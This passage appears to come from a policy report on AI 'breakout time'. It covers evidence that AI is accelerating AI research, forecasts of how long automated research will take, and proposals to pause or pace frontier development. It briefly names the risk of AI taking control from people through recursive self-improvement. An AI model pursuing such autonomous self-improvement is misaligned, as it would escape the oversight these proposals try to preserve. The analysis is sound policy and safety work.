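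OpenAI's series measures pretraining loss, the logarithm of the perplexity that Pachocki wants to use for a shared limit. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. A lower loss means better predictions. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) analyzed the figures OpenAI had published for 13 models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same set of the company's own code. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that.

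The ratio of seven compares two slopes on one scale, and nobody knows how much capability a given fall in loss represents. The earlier slope was also nearly flat, so even a moderate improvement would produce a large ratio. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. The test set was small, and the philosopher Toby Ord has suggested that the curve's shape may be an artifact of the measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this but thinks it possible.

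Even if the break is real, AI may not have caused it. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years. When it solved the problem, around March 2026, it could apply two years of human research and a large stock of unused compute at once. If so, the steep fall comes from OpenAI catching up, and it will end once the company has worked through the backlog. Because the break is so sudden, this explanation seems at least as likely as AI assistance.

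The loss data and Epoch AI's finding are consistent. Loss does not capture gains from reinforcement learning, which has produced much of the recent progress. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, which had about the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. In 2024, capabilities accelerated while OpenAI's loss hardly changed, so it is not surprising for loss to fall steeply in 2026 while the capability index stays on its trend.

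METR's researchers still thought the discrepancy needed explaining. In a research note of December 5, they suggested that models differ in how well they use several output tokens, the small pieces of text a model produces one after another. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that METR offered this only as a hypothesis. The hypothesis is sensible because loss measures how well a model predicts existing text, while most benchmarks score an answer that the model reaches after writing a great deal of its own.

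Together, the three series make it likely that Anthropic's models are improving faster than they were in 2025. They don't show whether the whole field is speeding up too, or how much of any speedup comes from AI. METR's range of 1.1 to 2.9 is proportionally about as wide as the gap between most rival estimates of Iran's breakout time. But analysts estimating Iran's breakout time started from the same stock of uranium, whereas for AI research the starting point is uncertain.

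### What only the companies can see

Outsiders usually test a model only after its release, when the company may already have a better one. Brinsa points out that METR got the date each model became available to most of Anthropic's employees, which shows how far the public record lags behind. METR worked from records and interviews and did not test the unreleased models itself.

Companies also know how they divide their compute, how quickly their training methods are becoming more efficient, and what slows their research. Anthropic let METR see much of this but redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks. It also dropped a planned check of how it split its compute between capabilities and safety. Anthropic said the redacted details could help other developers go faster. That is a reasonable concern, but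 METR wrote that readers had to rely on its judgment much more than would be ideal.

A company's published estimate can differ importantly from its private one. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI had sped up its research significantly but had not doubled its pace. According to Brinsa, Anthropic's private report gave a central estimate just below two and added that the true figure might plausibly exceed two. METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's leading indicators. Because Anthropic's threshold applies at two, outside readers most needed to know about this uncertainty, which the public statement omitted.

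IFP wants companies to publish much more of this. Its list includes:

- the performance of internal models on long and messy tasks, and the gap between internal and public models;
- the number of research staff and the amount of AI they use, over time;
- the compute spent on experiments that AI designed, compared with those that people designed;
- how often people review or step in, for each type of task;
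- how fast models are improving, and how much of the improvement comes from compute, data and better methods.

The third and fourth items would be especially useful for estimating breakout time because they bear directly on whether people still set the direction and pace of research. Neither can be inferred from benchmark scores or from how much code a company produces.

IFP wants disclosure of these figures to be voluntary. It wants Congress to require information on how companies manage the risks of automated research, along with incident reports, whistleblower protections, and the documents that describe how models should behave. California and New York already require frameworks that cover internal models, but neither state requires figures on automated research.

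Voluntary disclosure has had some success. OpenAI published its loss data in November, although this gave competitors a clearer view of its position, and Anthropic followed on December 4 with its own curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). But companies can stop publishing whenever they like, and they have the most reason to stop when a figure shows they are pulling ahead.

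IFP thinks the commercial objections are manageable because most leading companies in the United States and China probably already understand the general science. That argument is weaker for the details Anthropic withheld from METR's readers, because they concern one company's methods and bottlenecks. IFP accepts that some sensitive information should go only to the US government. Mowshowitz wants Congress to obtain METR's unredacted report, by subpoena if necessary.

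## How long could the step from partial to substantial automation take?

Published forecasts range from a few months to more than a decade, but none covers exactly the step from partial to substantial automation. Some start when AI can do a fifth of the work, others when it can do all the coding, and others on the day they were written. Most end at full automation or later, probably because a system that replaces every researcher is easier to define than one that does most of the work.

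These forecasts are still the closest equivalent to a breakout estimate for AI research. Like an analyst of Iran's nuclear program, the forecaster has to estimate how much work remains and how fast the developer will do it. But an AI company's researchers, unlike centrifuges, may well speed up as the work progresses, because their models improve.

### From a fifth of the tasks to all of them

In an early model that set the pattern for later ones, *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, Davidson (2023) asked how long AI would take to go from readily automating 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, to 100%. AI could "readily" automate a task if employers could profitably automate it within a year of making that a priority, and if there were enough chips to replace everyone who did it. Davidson called the 20% starting point fairly arbitrary.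 A single success such as automated driving could have been enough to reach 5%, and by 50% AI might already have transformed the world.

The estimate divides a gap in effective compute by the speed at which developers close it. The gap is how much more effective compute developers need to train AI that can do all the tasks than AI that can do a fifth of them. Davidson's best guess was 10,000 times as much, but anything from 10 to 100 million times seemed plausible. The speed is how fast the effective compute of the largest training run grows as methods improve, chips get cheaper and companies spend more.

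Davidson added complications one at a time. If people made all the progress without AI, a simple calculation gave 8 years, and a more careful one with additional bottlenecks gave about 12. The estimate fell to about 5 years once AI automated part of the research and boosted the economy. Davidson then ran the model many times with a range of plausible inputs, and the median for the whole economy was about 3 years.

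For tasks in software and hardware research, the median time was 4.3 years, and the middle 80% of results ranged from 1.6 to 14.6 years. This time is longer because AI research may be easier to automate than other work, in which case it would reach 20% automation earlier, before AI had sped up progress much.

In his personal guess, Davidson allowed for delays and sudden jumps that were not in the model. His median for research tasks was 5 years, with a 10% chance of a year or less and a 10% chance of 25 years or more. The upper figure is 25 times the lower one, a much wider spread than between most rival estimates of Iran's breakout time.

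Nobody recorded when Davidson's period began, either, because no company was counting tasks the way the definition requires. The leading companies have probably passed the 20% mark in their own research, so part of the period may already be over.

### Software that improves itself

Davidson's simulation let budgets and the supply of chips keep growing. In 2025 Forethought, a research organization that Davidson had joined, studied what would happen if AI improved only its own software on a fixed stock of chips. The outcome depends on whether doubling the total research effort to date more than doubles the software's efficiency. If it does, each further doubling of efficiency comes sooner than the last, but if efficiency less than doubles, progress slows down, however good the automated researchers are.

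Forethought's researchers guessed that such a software explosion had about a 60% chance of compressing more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, and about a 20% chance of compressing more than ten. These estimates start from the point when AI has fully automated AI research, so they cover the period after substantial automation. They still affect where the end point of a breakout threshold should be. If several years of progress can follow within months, a rule that stops developers only at full automation leaves very little margin for error.

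### The AI Futures Project's milestones

The AI Futures Project, a research group, divides the path into milestones. In its scenario *AI 2027*, the first is the superhuman coder. The scenario's *Timelines Forecast* defines this as a system with which a company could use 5% of its compute to run thirty times as many coding agents as it has research engineers. Each agent would finish its tasks thirty times as fast as the company's best engineer. The definition covers carrying out experiments but not choosing them.

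The group's later milestones depend on what a company would be willing to give up:

- **Automated Coder:** the leading company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.
- **Superhuman AI Researcher:** a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than have a team of the world's best human researchers without AI.
- **Top-expert-dominating AI:** AI is better than the top human experts at virtually all tasks.

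These definitions avoid the need to list and count research tasks. But companies are unlikely to face such a choice, so outsiders would have to guess what a company would choose.

Substantial automation falls between the Automated Coder, with which people may still decide what to work on, and the Superhuman AI Researcher, with which the company no longer needs them to. In a reply on the blog Interconnects, one defender of the fast view suggested that people without AI help might need about five years to get from superhuman coders to a superhuman AI researcher. The actual time would be shorter because AI systems would be helping. In *AI 2027*, the whole path from full coding automation to superintelligence takes place within a single year.

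In November 2026 the group moved its dates sharply forward. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, forecast that a Superhuman AI Researcher would probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slowed down a good deal. They gave a 35–65% chance that top-expert-dominating AI would arrive before 2028. Their main evidence was METR's study of Anthropic, from which they calculated that AI was making the company's progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. They used several methods:

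| What the method projects | Date for a Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|
| The recent pace of improvement in AI's research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Staff estimates of how much AI speeds up their work | Mid-2028 |
| The share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
| The growing research speedup from each point on a capability index | July or December 2027 |
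| The group's full model, restricted to runs that match METR's estimate | February 2027 |

The methods agree closely, but this is less reassuring than it looks because they depend heavily on evidence from one company. If Anthropic's speedup came from a training technique that it adopted a year after OpenAI, as nostalgebraist proposes, most of these dates would be too early.

Another problem with the last method is that its February 2027 date comes from simulated futures that were very unlikely under the model. In August, even the group's most aggressive forecast gave less than a 4% chance of a speedup this large by November. The world may be following one of those simulated futures, but the model may also be wrong in a way that makes all its runs unreliable. Lifland and colleagues looked for such an error and reached no strong conclusion.

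The economist Li Gan studies international agreements to pause AI. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) assumes that the step from the Automated Coder to top-expert-dominating AI takes 18 months, a figure from an AI Futures Project example, and repeats the main results with 36 months, calling the numbers illustrative. Gan also assumes that the same compute yields progress ten times as fast at the end of the period as at the start, so the first half of the distance takes about 15 of the 18 months and the second half about 3. A regulator who assumed steady progress would therefore badly overestimate the time remaining.

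### METR's simpler model

METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) starts from a guess that AI could automate 25–50% of AI research tasks in January 2026. Its median date for passing 99% automation is in 2032. Kwa built the model in about 15 hours as an alternative to the AI Futures Project's model, with 8 parameters instead of 33.

In this model people do only the tasks that AI cannot, and extra work on one task cannot make up for missing work on another. The gain in research labor is therefore:

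speedup = 1 / (1 − share of tasks automated)

When AI can do half the tasks, research staff get through their work twice as fast. At 99% they get through it a hundred times as fast, so most of the speedup comes near the end. This labor then goes into a second equation:

growth of S = (L / (1 − f))^α × C^ζ × S^(1 − β)

Here S is the efficiency of AI software, L the number of human researchers, f the share of tasks automated and C the amount of compute. The exponents α and ζ set how much additional labor and compute help, and β sets how quickly further improvements get harder. More efficient software and more compute give better AI, which automates a larger share of the tasks, and the cycle repeats.

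Kwa made several cautious assumptions, including that AI never automates quite everything and that superhuman research taste brings no extra acceleration. However, the parameter values are mostly educated guesses, and Kwa put little weight on the exact date. AI would be doing most of the work before automation reached 99%, but the model does not separate judgment from coding, so it cannot show when human work would stop limiting the speed of research.

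Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, expects a much longer wait. He gave 2040 as his median date for full automation in a discussion with Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project. Patel (2026) hosted the discussion and summarized it in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*. The table gives the durations and dates as published.

| Forecast | Clock starts | Clock stops | Duration or date |
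|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson, simulation | AI can automate 20% of software and hardware research tasks | 100% of those tasks | Median 4.3 years |
| Davidson, personal guess | Same | Same | Median 5 years |
| Forethought | Full automation of AI research | More than 3 years' worth of further progress | Less than 1 year (about 60% likely) |
| *AI 2027* scenario | Full coding automation | Superintelligence | Within 2027 |
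| Reply on Interconnects | Superhuman coder | Superhuman AI researcher | About 5 years without AI help |
| Gan, scenario | Automated Coder | Top-expert-dominating AI | 18 months, or 36 in a slower version |
| METR | January 2026, with 25–50% of tasks automated | More than 99% | Median 2032 |
| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | Probably 2027 |
| Erdil | November 2026 | Full automation | Median 2040 |

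The estimates differ partly because they use different end points. Erdil's full automation probably includes work far beyond AI research, so 2040 and 2027 are not directly comparable. Much of the remaining disagreement is about how hard new ideas are to find, how much experiments depend on compute, and how much human judgment research still needs.

### Do ideas get harder faster than AI gets better?

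Researchers tend to make the easy improvements first, so each further gain takes more work. In METR's model, this effect and the size of the capability gain needed to automate more tasks were the two factors that delayed automation most. Kwa found that even when ideas got harder to find at close to the fastest rate considered plausible, the median date for 99% automation moved only to 2034. It moved past 2036 only when both factors were set to pessimistic values.

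Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimated how much AI must be helping Anthropic's researchers if the company's models are improving twice as fast as before. Progress comes from better methods and more training compute, so if compute is growing no faster than it was, methods must be improving roughly two to three times as fast. Finding better methods takes both labor and experiments. If the two matter about equally, AI must have multiplied the researchers' labor by the square of that speedup, or about four to nine.

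Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so Cotra put the current figure at perhaps ten, as if Anthropic's researchers had ten days for each day that passed outside. The twelvefold estimate from Anthropic's staff polls is close, but it is weak evidence for an exact number.

Cotra argues that this could compound, and that a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. But on Cotra's figures, Anthropic needed about ten times the labor to double its pace. It will need still more just to keep that pace, because the problems keep getting harder and its human workforce is growing at about the old rate. Progress will speed up further only if better models add labor faster than the harder problems require it. A short run of data from one company is not enough to tell whether they will.

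### Experiments and compute

Automated researchers are of limited use without chips to test their ideas on, and forecasters disagree about how much compute matters relative to labor. Cotra gave the two equal weight, while METR's model gives compute between about two-thirds and nine-tenths of the weight. In both cases, adding labor always helps, but with diminishing returns. The AI Futures Project assumes that labor and compute are somewhat worse substitutes for each other, so adding more of only one speeds up progress only up to a point.

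The weight given to labor hardly changes METR's date. Kwa attributes this to the rapid growth of both labor and compute, which lets progress continue whichever matters more. That holds only while companies keep adding chips. If the stock of chips is fixed, as in Forethought's case, all the growth has to come from better software and the labor it provides, and a shortage of experiments could stop the process.

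*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR's team at Anthropic found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Mowshowitz adds that METR saw no strong diminishing returns. These findings provide some direct evidence against an early slowdown at one well-supplied company, but little evidence about a developer with fewer chips or about the years after 2027. Readers also cannot check the redacted details.

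### How much judgment is left to people?

If people must still do a tenth of the work, METR's formula caps the gain in labor at tenfold, however fast AI does the rest. A small remaining need for human judgment, most likely research taste, could therefore slow the whole process.

The fast forecasts assume that AI's research taste is already good. In the median run behind the AI Futures Project's February 2027 date, it matched that of a median researcher by September 2026. IFP cites some evidence of rapid improvement from Anthropic, where models became proficient over eight months at open-ended tasks from its technical staff that had no clear specification and required choosing among several approaches. But in METR's November test, none of the evaluations that models designed was useful, and a median researcher would presumably produce a useful one occasionally. If taste is less advanced than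 in the median run, the February date is too early even if everything else in the model is right.

Research taste may also matter less than it seems. A company with cheap automated engineers could try many mediocre ideas instead of choosing a few good ones. Trying many ideas depends on compute, so it is hard to judge the limits from taste and compute separately.

### The case for a slow step

Erdil told Patel that his main disagreement with Kokotajlo was over the software-only feedback loop. In the fast scenario, better AI uses a fixed pool of compute and data so much more efficiently that perhaps ten years of progress happens in six months. Erdil thought there was too little evidence to be very confident in this and gave it a 10–20% chance over the next three years. Kokotajlo put it above 50%.

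For 2027, Erdil expected AI systems that can beat any video game on the Steam store and control robots in simple physical tasks, such as folding laundry, at roughly human speed. One can expect this much of AI and still doubt that it can replace the people who run a research program, so Erdil's position does not depend on a low opinion of AI.

IFP raises the possibility that full automation would only keep capabilities growing at the current rate. As ideas have become harder to find, companies have kept progress going by hiring more people and buying more chips. When they can no longer expand as quickly, automated researchers might only make up for the slower expansion. IFP also mentions that a shortage of data could limit progress, and that gains on problems with checkable answers might not carry over to messy real-world work.

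Some doubts come from experience outside the AI companies. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) answers a commenter who uses AI at work every day and sees nothing there like the predicted transformation. Patel agrees that current models lack basic learning abilities, which makes them less productive in ordinary jobs. Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, argues that no laboratory milestone will suddenly put everyone out of work. But Narayanan is writing about the whole economy and allows that recursive self-improvement could bring a break with the past. AI research could move much faster than AI spreads through other workplaces.

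FutureSearch's doubts carry some weight because the forecasting company contributed to *AI 2027*, supplying estimates for the steps from automated engineers to automated researchers and beyond. It expected the scenario's developments to come much later, even if they happened in the same order.

Kokotajlo replied to Erdil that companies are close to automating the whole research process, which he thought slightly more likely than not to happen in 2027, and that today's weaknesses will then disappear quickly. For example, models need far more data than people do to learn something new, but automated researchers could work on that problem too. This is a good answer to anyone who expects current weaknesses to last for decades. It is less useful for estimating how long the step from partial to substantial automation will take, because until research is automated, companies have to make progress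 with models that still have those weaknesses.

Patel (2026) relies more on an analogy in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*. AI improved very quickly in fields where software can check the answers, and much of AI research also has measurable results, such as whether a training method lowers the loss. The analogy supports the idea that AI could quickly take over well-defined experiments. It is weaker support for a quick takeover of choosing research directions, which has no such quick test.

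METR's evidence from Anthropic cannot settle the dispute with Erdil, because the company's compute kept growing while its progress sped up. Nobody has yet observed what better AI achieves with a fixed stock of chips. But even if Erdil is right about software alone, the step could still be short, because a company racing toward substantial automation would keep adding chips if it could.

The two sides of this argument disagree less than their dates suggest. By Patel's account, both thought that a 20% chance of AI surpassing every human expert before 2029 was enough to require serious planning. For a safety threshold, the probability that the step is very short may matter more than its median length.

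### How past forecasts have fared

Nobody can yet check a forecast of the whole step, because no company has completed it. Kwa did not expect that anyone could test METR's model on earlier years either, since AI automated very little research before 2025. Forecasters can only check their predictions about the early part of the step, and some of these predicted faster progress than occurred while others predicted slower progress.

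AI progress in 2025 was slower than the more aggressive forecasts. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, had seen reasonable arguments that models might reach eight-hour time horizons by that August, but progress was only somewhat faster than before. Time horizons were doubling about every 135 days, compared with 185 in 2024 and 210 over the longer run. *AI 2027* also predicted faster progress than occurred. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that progress on its quantitative measures had been about 65% as fast as predicted. By July, more data had raised the estimate to about 75%.

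By then, AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) had already put full coding automation about three to five years later than the group's previous model had, largely because the group expected less help from partly automated research. Within a year this correction looked like a mistake. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that early in 2026 Kokotajlo moved his median date for an Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland made a similar change.

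The method changed along with the dates. The earlier models relied on extending the trend in time horizons, and *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* had examined the first of them part by part. Kwa showed that in the later version, a single parameter, which governs whether time horizons grow faster than exponentially, could move the date for an Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) acknowledged in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that nobody knew which time horizon would correspond to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite one would. They came to prefer estimates of how much AI speeds up software engineers, which measure the effect more directly but depend on staff reports that may be too optimistic.

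Forecasters outside the group have also been too cautious. In an earlier post, Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, expected AI to roughly double the speed of research engineering inside the leading companies by early 2027. If Cotra's reasoning is roughly right, Anthropic had exceeded that speedup by autumn 2026. Early in 2026, Patel would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away, but by November Patel expected it by 2030.

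The size of the latest revision is a problem for anyone who wants to base a rule on these forecasts. In August 2026 even Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the update's forecasters, gave only a 50% chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher before 2029. Less than three months later, all of them thought 2027 likely. If a rule required companies to stay at least a year away from that milestone, the leading company would have clearly complied on the August forecasts, but would have been close to breaching the rule or already in breach on the November ones. Iran's estimated breakout time also fell sharply over the years, but mostly because Iran added centrifuges and uranium that inspectors could count, whereas the main new evidence behind the AI revision was a single study of one company.

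## What limits based on AI breakout time have been proposed?

A limit based on forecasts of automated AI research needs a wide margin if those forecasts can shift as much as they did between August and November 2026. The September 2026 essay on AI breakout time proposes such a margin. It would pause frontier development at a point where a skilled, well-funded team would still need at least two to three years to reach gravely dangerous capabilities. Other proposals cap capability or compute, or leave the threshold to be set later, but they all depend on some view of how quickly a violator could reach dangerous capabilities. Gan's model of agreements to pause AI explores how that speed would change over the course of a pause.

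### A pause two to three years from danger

The author wrote the essay quickly, to publish it before a summit between President Trump and President Xi in late September, and acknowledged that parts of it were underspecified. The author prefers a time limit to simpler pauses, such as freezing each company at its current level or capping them all at the leader's level, because even harmless models could leave too little time to catch a violator.

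Setting the limit requires defining danger. The essay first describes it as AI that could take control from people or help individuals carry out mass-casualty attacks. To set the number, the essay uses a slightly different end point, either fully autonomous recursive self-improvement or the ability to carry out biological attacks on people. A developer might approach one of these without getting much closer to the other, so a regulator would need a separate estimate for each.

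The target of two to three years includes an allowance for error. The author wants to be confident that the true breakout time is at least one year, and would rather aim for three years and get one than aim for one year and get four months. The author admits that both the target and the one-year minimum are judgments. The essay calls the minimum somewhat arbitrary and defends it partly by noting that many organizations hold their top-level meetings once a year. The allowance covers an estimate that is three times too long, which may not be enough, since the median in Davidson's personal guess for research tasks was five times as long as the fast end of the range.

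To meet this target, companies would have to give up models they already have. The author thinks full recursive self-improvement is only one to two years away at current rates, so the leading developers are already too close. The author tentatively proposes destroying the weights of at least GPT-6 and Anthropic's Mythos and Fable 5.1. This would set developers back only as far as the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and which the author estimates are six to eight months behind the leaders. On these figures, deleting models would probably not provide a three-year buffer, and limits on chips would have to supply the rest. As an illustration, without a calculation, the author suggests that a pause permitting GPT-6 might have about the same breakout time as one that permits only the older Fable 5.0 but twice as many chips.

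The limit would also be adjustable. The author expects a pause to include a ban on research into more efficient methods, but assumes some of this research would happen anyway and become public. In the essay's example, the best permitted model is 20% more powerful than its predecessor, and someone leaks a method that makes AI 20% more efficient. The authority in charge should then strongly consider ordering the destruction of the newer model and lowering the limit to the older one. If someone released an open-weight model above the limit, the authority should reduce the number of chips each developer may hold.

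The Iran deal had no such rule, so the breakout time under its limits fell once Iran's engineers had learned to run better centrifuges. The essay's rule would tighten the limits to make up for new knowledge. But the authority would be ordering companies to delete valuable products based on an estimate, and the essay gives no method for making one.

### Plan A's shared ceiling

The AI Futures Project published a more detailed plan, *AI 2040*, in July 2026. It is a scenario in which the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The group calls it Plan A because it is a recommendation rather than a prediction. According to *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an 80,000 Hours interview with Daniel Kokotajlo, the group gives something like it a 5–20% chance of happening.

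In the Plan A scenario, the two governments prohibit rapid intelligence explosions driven by automated research and set a common ceiling on AI capability. According to *Introducing Plan A*, by a writer who contributed to the scenario, they raise this ceiling together from the early 2030s, then pause in the mid-2030s at AI around the level of top human experts. Very large numbers of these systems then work on how to make more capable AI safe. Development resumes in 2040, but the pause could continue indefinitely if the problem remained unsolved.

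This pause comes at a much higher capability level than the essay's limit. AI that matches the top experts could presumably do AI research without people, which is part of the danger the essay describes. Kokotajlo accepts the shorter warning because he wants AI to help with safety research. He doubts that human researchers alone could make superintelligence safe even in a decade, but finds it plausible that a billion trustworthy AI researchers, thinking at a hundred times human speed, could do it in a few years. A lower limit gives governments more time to stop a violator but leaves safety researchers with weaker AI assistants. The choice between the two plans depends largely on how much safety research can achieve with models like today's.

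Since a violator with expert-level AI could move quickly, Plan A relies on other protections. Companies would have to publish nearly everything about how they train models, which would also help several companies and countries reach the same level. The plan also tries to make progress reversible. Kokotajlo worries that compute will keep growing during the deal, so that if the deal collapsed, the race would resume with ten or a hundred times as much. The new data centers would have kill switches that the rival controls, or stand in third countries where either side could destroy them without a war. The scenario puts the American data centers in Mongolia and the Chinese ones in Canada.

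Destroying the new data centers would return both countries to roughly the compute they had before the deal. Their researchers would still know what they had learned since then, and under Plan A most of that would be public.

Plan A uses breakout time mainly to decide how long the deal may last. *Introducing Plan A* cites the group's calculation that a hidden project, using the small share of chips that inspectors had missed, would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. The deal has to achieve its purpose within this estimated sneakout time. The post also warns that arms control agreements tend to collapse, and that better chips and methods could eventually let a small laboratory train dangerous AI. One of Plan A's authors estimated about a 50% chance that an international slowdown would break down or seriously degrade within ten years.

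In the LessWrong discussion of the AI Futures Project's announcement, one reader criticized the plan, arguing that limits on large data centers would not be enough if researchers kept publishing more efficient methods until modest hardware could run superhuman AI. A commenter replied that this overstated the problem, because Plan A includes significant attempts to slow such research.

An episode in *AI 2040* shows how difficult this could be. Researchers find a way for models to keep learning while in use. Because research is public, companies and nonprofits worldwide soon notice, and the discovery would also help any hidden project. Chinese regulators think it is fine, while American regulators and outside risk assessors find it alarming. The two governments would then have to agree on whether the breakthrough was safe under their common ceiling, when it might already have shortened a violator's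 breakout time.

Another participant in the discussion preferred a variant called Plan A*, which would let research on methods continue but slow it down by severely restricting the supply of chips. They thought it would gain 15 to 30 years in many cases.

### Caps on training compute

A draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a US nonprofit that considers superintelligence an extinction risk, also relies on limiting compute. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose a coalition led by the United States and China. It would control training according to the number of arithmetic operations used:

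| Operations in a training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Below 10²² | No approval or monitoring |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ | Approval and monitoring |
| Above 10²⁴ | Prohibited |

MIRI's *Summary* adds a lower cap of 10²³ operations for post-training, the later stages that refine an existing model. The treaty would cover any cluster of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, so it would leave out most home and personal use.

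Scher and colleagues deliberately set the caps low because nobody knows how much training would produce dangerous capabilities, and they consider a cap that is too high much worse than one that is too low. The upper cap was below the training compute of some models that anyone could download in 2025, including DeepSeek-R1 (about 4 × 10²⁴ operations, by their estimate) and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B (about 5 × 10²⁴). People could keep using existing models, but no one could train another on that scale.

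As training methods improve, a fixed cap would permit increasingly capable models. The treaty therefore lets the parties change the caps and prohibits research that advances toward superintelligence or makes the agreement harder to verify. The cap on operations is precise, but its effect depends on this research ban, which is much harder to define and enforce.

The treaty contains no minimum breakout time, but Scher and colleagues use catch-up times to explain why so many countries would have to join. If the United States paused alone, they estimate, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months. If only the United States and China paused, the next competitor would probably need a couple of years. These estimates cover only the time needed to reach the frontier, not the additional time needed to get from there to superintelligence.

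The draft treaty was meant to stop progress before AI could automate AI research. A year later, companies are well into partial automation, so the treaty would now stop progress closer to that point. In the conference version, Scher, Abecassis and Barnett (2026) still judged the treaty technically sufficient if governments adopted it immediately, but warned that further advances could weaken it and that the political will did not exist.

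### Pacing only after a threshold

The July 2026 letter from AI company employees asks for tools to slow AI development, but it mentions no level of capability, speed, compute or time remaining at which to use them. The letter, reproduced in Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, warns of "a real risk" that capabilities accelerate beyond people's ability to understand or control the systems, and says that society may need the option to buy time. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it as companies, and Willison (2026) reported 1,324 signatures in early August.

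Nolan called the wording careful and slightly vague, which probably helped attract signatures. Micah Carroll of OpenAI signed because the world might urgently want a coordinated slowdown or even an indefinite ban. Another OpenAI employee signed but opposed any stop. Nate Soares of MIRI complained that the letter was still "softpedaling" the danger. People with such different views could agree to prepare for a slowdown, but would probably not agree on a threshold for starting one.

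IFP tried to turn the request into a policy. It divided the letter's case into three claims: that companies are close to fully automating AI research, that this would be seriously risky, and that having the option to pace it is a good response. It found empirical support for the first claim, though with much uncertainty. The other two rest more on qualitative arguments, but IFP could not rule them out.

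Under IFP's version of pacing, experts would first specify which automated research activities are likely to pose severe risks and set thresholds for them. If a company exceeded a threshold, the government would give it incentives to move staff and compute to other work, such as serving customers, developing new applications, making models safer or helping society withstand their misuse. Capabilities might still improve much faster than they do today. IFP does not think the current degree of automation justifies such measures.

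IFP wants the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US Department of Commerce, to prepare guidelines now with advice from AI companies, chipmakers and outside evaluators. The guidelines would cover thresholds for unacceptable risk, the human oversight that automated research requires, and how to divide resources between capabilities and safety. IFP thinks the guidelines would be useful mainly for the planning involved and does not expect anyone to follow them exactly. Exceeding a threshold would only be a reason to consider shifting resources.

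A conditional rule could win support from people who disagree about whether automation will cause a dangerous acceleration, because those who doubt it give up little by accepting a threshold they think no company will ever reach. But IFP leaves the numbers to later analysis, and it lists as an open question how long policymakers have to decide. Without an estimate of that time, nobody can tell whether a threshold would apply early enough.

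Moving compute to customers also gives less protection than removing it, because a company that left the arrangement could return the same chips to research, and by then it might have many more of them. Kokotajlo favors a related numerical limit, such as requiring companies to use 80% of their compute for customers and at most 20% for research. That would slow research while the rule was in force, but it would not limit the total compute a company could use if it broke the rule.

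### How a pause could lose its protection

Gan examines this problem in a pause between two countries, a leader and a follower that starts six months behind. Capability runs from 0 at the Automated Coder to 1 at top-expert-dominating AI. The follower advances through its own research and by learning from the leader, for example when the leader's methods spread:

follower's monthly progress = own research + 0.106 × (leader's capability − follower's capability)

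The follower thus closes about a tenth of the remaining gap each month by learning from the leader. At first this accounts for 81% of its progress. If the leader stops, the follower has less to learn as it catches up, and must close the last part of the gap mostly through its own slower research. So it needs 12 months to catch up, although it started only six months behind. Scher and colleagues' six-month figure for a US-only pause could be too short for the same reason.

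However, Gan took the 12-month figure from an example by the AI Futures Project and chose the model's rates to reproduce it. The 81% follows from that choice, not from any measurement of how much Chinese developers learn from American ones.

Next, Gan supposes that both countries stop improving capabilities but continue safety research. The capability gap between them stays the same while compute doubles every six months. Gan assumes that four times as much compute makes research only twice as fast, so research capacity doubles every year. A government that started a secret program late in the pause would therefore catch up faster than one that started early, because it would have more compute to close the same gap. The follower's catch-up time falls from 12 months at the start of the pause to 8.61 months after one year and 5.74 months after two.

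As catch-up time shrinks, so does the time available to respond. Gan defines the response window as catch-up time minus any delay in restarting the leader's program. This window includes the time needed to detect a violation, so the leader has even less time to act after discovering one. If detecting a secret program takes ten months, the leader could respond in time to one that began at the start of the pause. But if the follower began cheating a year into the pause, it would overtake the leader before being detected.

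Gan then asks when both governments would choose to keep the agreement. The model assigns a value to each outcome:

| Outcome for a country | Assumed value |
|---|---|
| It advances secretly and the rival does not respond | 3.2 |
| Both countries pause | 2.5 |
| Both countries race | 1.0 |
| It keeps waiting while the rival advances | 0.6 |

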